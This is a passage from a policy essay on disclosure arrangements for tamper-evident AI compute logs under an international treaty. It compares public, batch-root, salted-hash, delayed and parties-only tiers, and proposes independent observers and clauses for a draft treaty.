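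Under full publication, everyone can see the five-day surge in its first hour, when entries jump to 3,000. Under the delay, the public sees the same hourly figures 90 days later, when a product launch may be over but a year-long project would still be running. Under the other three arrangements, only the parties see the surge, and the public hears of it only if an official discloses it.

Suppose a newspaper quotes an unnamed official who wrongly claims that the operator rewrote last week's log. Under full publication or batch roots, anyone who saved an earlier checkpoint can test the claim in minutes. With salted hashes, outsiders can't test it, and the operator can publicly disprove it only by opening the hashes from before and after that week. That reveals two tree sizes, and the difference between them is the week's total of 168,000 entries, the kind of figure the salt was meant to hide.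 With delayed publication, the public can't test the claim for 90 days unless the operator publishes early. Under parties-only access, the public can't test it at all and has to rely on what a government says.

If a harmless software update tripled the count, though, full publication could also lead an analyst to announce mistakenly that banned research had begun. A consistency proof can't refute that claim, so the operator would have to show inspectors the entries and wait for them to report. With batch roots, the analyst would have no count to misread. Under either arrangement, an accident such as a restored backup could still produce conflicting signatures.

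In the last test, the host announces that it is leaving the treaty, and its site stops signing the same day. Under the first three arrangements, everyone notices within the hour. With the delay, the operator can keep releasing old checkpoints for 90 days without revealing that signing has stopped. It can also stop immediately and withhold the last 2,160, which cover the months when the host was presumably preparing to leave. To prevent this withholding, the treaty would have to let the other members release their copies.

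A state that leaves the treaty also keeps every count it received from other members' sites. Withholding the counts from the public doesn't prevent this, so no state should put anything in the parties-only tier that it couldn't accept a former member having.

| Arrangement | Fork shown to one party | Two parties collude after the fact | Five-day surge | False claim of rewriting | Host stops logging and leaves | Tempo the public learns |
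| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | That party, within an hour | Outsiders within an hour, or the next reader of the altered records | Everyone, within an hour | Anyone can refute it within an hour | Everyone, within an hour | Every hour's count |
| Batch roots | That party, within an hour, with the clearest proof | Outsiders within an hour, or the next reader of the altered records | Parties, within an hour | Anyone can refute it within an hour | Everyone, within an hour | None |
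| Salted hash | That party, within an hour | Only a later reader who has the old hashes opened | Parties, within an hour | Parties can; the operator must reveal a total to convince others | Everyone, within an hour | None, unless the operator opens its hashes |
| 90-day delay | That party, when it asks another or after 90 days | Nobody, if they act within 90 days | Parties within an hour, the public after 90 days | Parties at once, anyone else after 90 days | Parties within an hour, the public perhaps 90 days later | Every hour's count, 90 days late |
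| Parties only | That party, if it asks another | Nobody | Parties, within an hour | Parties only | Parties, within an hour | None, apart from leaks |

Delayed publication offers the worst trade-off, since it eventually reveals the full tempo of logged activity and still fails against collusion. A salted hash would be a reasonable fallback for a site where the host refuses even batch roots.

### A tiered scheme in operation

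Batch roots leave one gap, because only the parties see the surge and outsiders can't tell whether any of them looked into it. Accredited observers bound to confidentiality could fill that gap. The scheme below adds them to the batch roots. It combines the parts described so far, and nobody has tried it.

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | The outer log's checkpoint and consistency proof | Within 15 minutes of each hour |
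| Accredited observers | All 4,096 hashes in each padded batch | Within the hour |
| | The number of real entries in each batch | After 90 days |
| States parties | The number of real entries in each batch | Within the hour |
| Inspecting agency | The counts, and the seeds that identify dummy entries | Within the hour |
| | Any entry it asks to read | At the site, within 24 hours |

The hashes for one site take up about 1.1 gigabytes a year. Observers can use them to rebuild every root and catch faults such as a flipped bit. Dummy entries look the same as real ones, so the hashes don't reveal the pace of activity. One place in each batch holds the hour's count together with a random value, so the operator can't revise the count before observers receive it.

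Suppose the first hour of the surge ends at 10 a.m. on a Monday. By 10:15 the public log has gained one item, as it does every hour. The parties see 3,000 entries instead of the previous 1,000, and the agency asks the site what changed and picks 50 entries for its inspectors to read on Tuesday. The observers rebuild Monday's roots and find them correct, but they don't learn of the surge until the counts reach them 90 days later. They then ask the agency what it did and publish whether they got a satisfactory answer, without giving the figures. If the agency did nothing, the public learns that a little over three months after the surge.

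The form of the inspecting agency would depend on how many states join the treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties the states inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases. The paper argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, which would matter after a mistaken accusation. In a treaty between two states, the agency would probably be the other state's inspectors, so the last two tiers would merge.

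Any state should be free to open more of its own data at any time. Closing a tier should require every member's consent and a year's notice, and should affect only the hours after it closes. Two colluding governments could still agree to close the public tier, but outsiders would have a year's warning. In an emergency, the head of the agency might hold back the observers' counts for 30 days. Nobody should be able to hold back the hourly roots, because a gap in them can't be repaired.

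### Choosing observers and keeping them independent

The case for observers resembles an argument about AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency alone can't let people judge a company's safety claims, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them. Other industries let independent auditors read the private material and publish their conclusions. The paper proposes the same for AI, with four levels of assurance. The highest, which the paper considered not yet feasible in January 2026, would include tamper-evident logging and several independently selected audit teams.

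Several of those authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still a good one for a treaty log's entries and counts, but it doesn't apply to the roots. Checking a consistency proof requires no confidential data or expert judgment, so there is no reason to reserve that job for accredited people.

A treaty might require five observer bodies from at least four countries. National science academies could nominate candidates, each state could strike out two, and the observers could be drawn by lot from those left. Giving the host a full veto would be a mistake, because it could hold out for friendly observers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), requires the inspected state to approve the members of a challenge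 inspection team. That is understandable for people who will walk around a secure building, but observers who only receive data don't need the host's approval.

The nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO) has contracts with outside scientists that offer a partial model. Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and Saragiotis (2023) explain that researchers who sign one may publish new findings from the monitoring data. The CTBTO policy for contractors likewise provides that its restrictions "will not exclude the presentation of data or products". An observer's contract would need to be more specific. It should forbid publishing the counts but expressly allow the observer to publish a verdict, a root that doesn't match its hashes, or the fact that data never arrived.

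Without that permission, an observer could easily come to depend on the people it watches. Brundage and colleagues already see this in AI testing, where companies let evaluators in voluntarily and an evaluator who wants access to the next model may feel pressure to omit or soften a damaging finding. Under a treaty, the pressure could come from the host government, the agency whose work the observers review, or whoever pays them.

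Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that people moving between auditors and companies wait out a cooling-off period, and that no auditor depend on one client for much of its revenue. Other professions set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Under the proposal, an oversight body could withdraw accreditation, and several governments would appoint its board so that no single one controlled it. The paper leaves open who should pay. A levy on every monitored site, fixed for several years ahead, would at least avoid having an operator pay its own observers.

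A single term that can't be renewed would remove observers' incentive to please the host, but it could also drive away expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that a seven-year limit on staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already does this. The treaty could instead limit the terms of the observer bodies and let their staff move to the next one. Staff may be hard to find anyway. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on assessing the safety of the most capable AI. But checking hash trees calls for cryptographers, who are easier to find.

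The power to withdraw accreditation needs the most care, because a state could use it to punish an observer for an embarrassing report. The treaty could allow withdrawal only for proven leaks and give the host no vote. Even if every observer became too timid to be useful, outsiders could still find a public fork from the hourly roots, but they would lose the check on whether the agency investigates what it sees.

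### What the MIRI draft would need to add

Scher and colleagues don't provide for activity logs, but a log would fit under Article VII of their draft, which lets the treaty's technical body require operators to declare their workloads. (The word "checkpoints" does occur in the draft, where it means saved copies of a model in training.)

Article X requires that body to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, a right no other member has. The Executive Council, which at first consists of those two states, may share sensitive information with members it invites to its discussions. Under this draft, "parties-only" checkpoints might be available to just two parties. The test-ban organization treats its members more equally. Every signatory has "the right of full access to all monitoring data",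 according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

The public would get information mainly through Article XIII, which lets the technical body share details publicly if its Director-General thinks disclosure may be needed to reduce the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity. A forked log at one site might not meet that test. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a Director-General would need some courage to publish evidence against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this article and the confidentiality rules, but reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes detailed reports despite a similar rule.

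The gap matters most under Article XII, which permits military action against a data center as a last resort. The attacking state must publicly identify the activities and assets it targeted, but the article doesn't require it to publish its evidence. If that evidence included a rewritten log, public roots would let outsiders check that part of the case.

A visibility clause would have to make everything the operator signs for the outer log public by default, except what a list exempts. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the other way round, since guidance from the OPCW (2008) gives states the right to classify the information they submit. Under that rule, states could close a log to the public one field at a time.

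The list of closed fields would cover the contents of entries, their random values, the hourly counts, the dummy seeds, inclusion proofs and site coordinates. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic information such as location or computing capacity can leak other strategic secrets, which supports some caution here. The chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets states protect sensitive material only if they still meet their obligation to demonstrate compliance. A log treaty could apply a similar limit by keeping a field closed to the public only while the inspecting agency can read it.

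Each state would also need a right to publish its own checkpoints and counts, as each side had for its own forces under New START. A government could abuse this right by publishing only in quiet months. To prevent that, the clause could require a state to release a full quarter's data at a time and to announce beforehand which quarter it will release.

If a log forks, the clause should let anyone who holds two conflicting signed checkpoints of the outer log publish them at once, since they contain no closed fields. The official finding should wait until the state has had time to explain. Article XI of the draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain, which is enough time to check whether a restored backup caused the fork. If the proof includes closed fields, the agency could confirm the conflict publicly and withhold the figures.

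No government should have to make the accusation first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states historically haven't called for challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, and they recommend automatic triggers. Two conflicting signatures would make a good trigger because a computer can recognize them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That is sensible for sanctions, but extending the rule to evidence would give colluding governments a veto. The draft's whistleblower protection also needs to cover people who publish information, since it mentions only those who take it to the coalition or a member state.

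The clause would also need its own amendment rule. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore abolish the public tier on their own, even when outsiders most needed it.

### Opening more later

A treaty's members can agree at any time to open a closed field. The test-ban network's stations detected the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but the organization had no arrangements for sharing the data. According to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*, the disaster, which killed more than 200,000 people, helped persuade members to permit some civil uses of the data.

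A treaty cannot make a field secret again for hours already published, because people will have kept copies. New START ended the detailed public tables, but analysts still had the old ones. Old counts can also become more revealing with time. If an analyst learns in 2030 exactly when in 2027 a company trained a certain model at a site, they could look up the site's counts for that period, see what such a run looks like there, and search the rest of the series for others.

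Roots, by contrast, don't convince outsiders if they are published late. If nobody outside the treaty held March's roots in March, the operator can't prove itself with them in June, because it could have made them up in June. A treaty that starts closed and opens later can release true counts for its early years, but it can never give outsiders independent proof that nobody rewrote the logs from those years before the opening.

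It therefore makes sense to publish the roots from the first hour and keep the counts closed at first. Members could reconsider the counts at the review conferences that the MIRI draft schedules every three years. But opening them would require the agreement of the governments that benefit from secrecy, and public access can shrink from one treaty to the next, as it did with New START. To avoid this problem, the treaty could open each count automatically after ten years unless the host publicly gave a reason to keep it closed.
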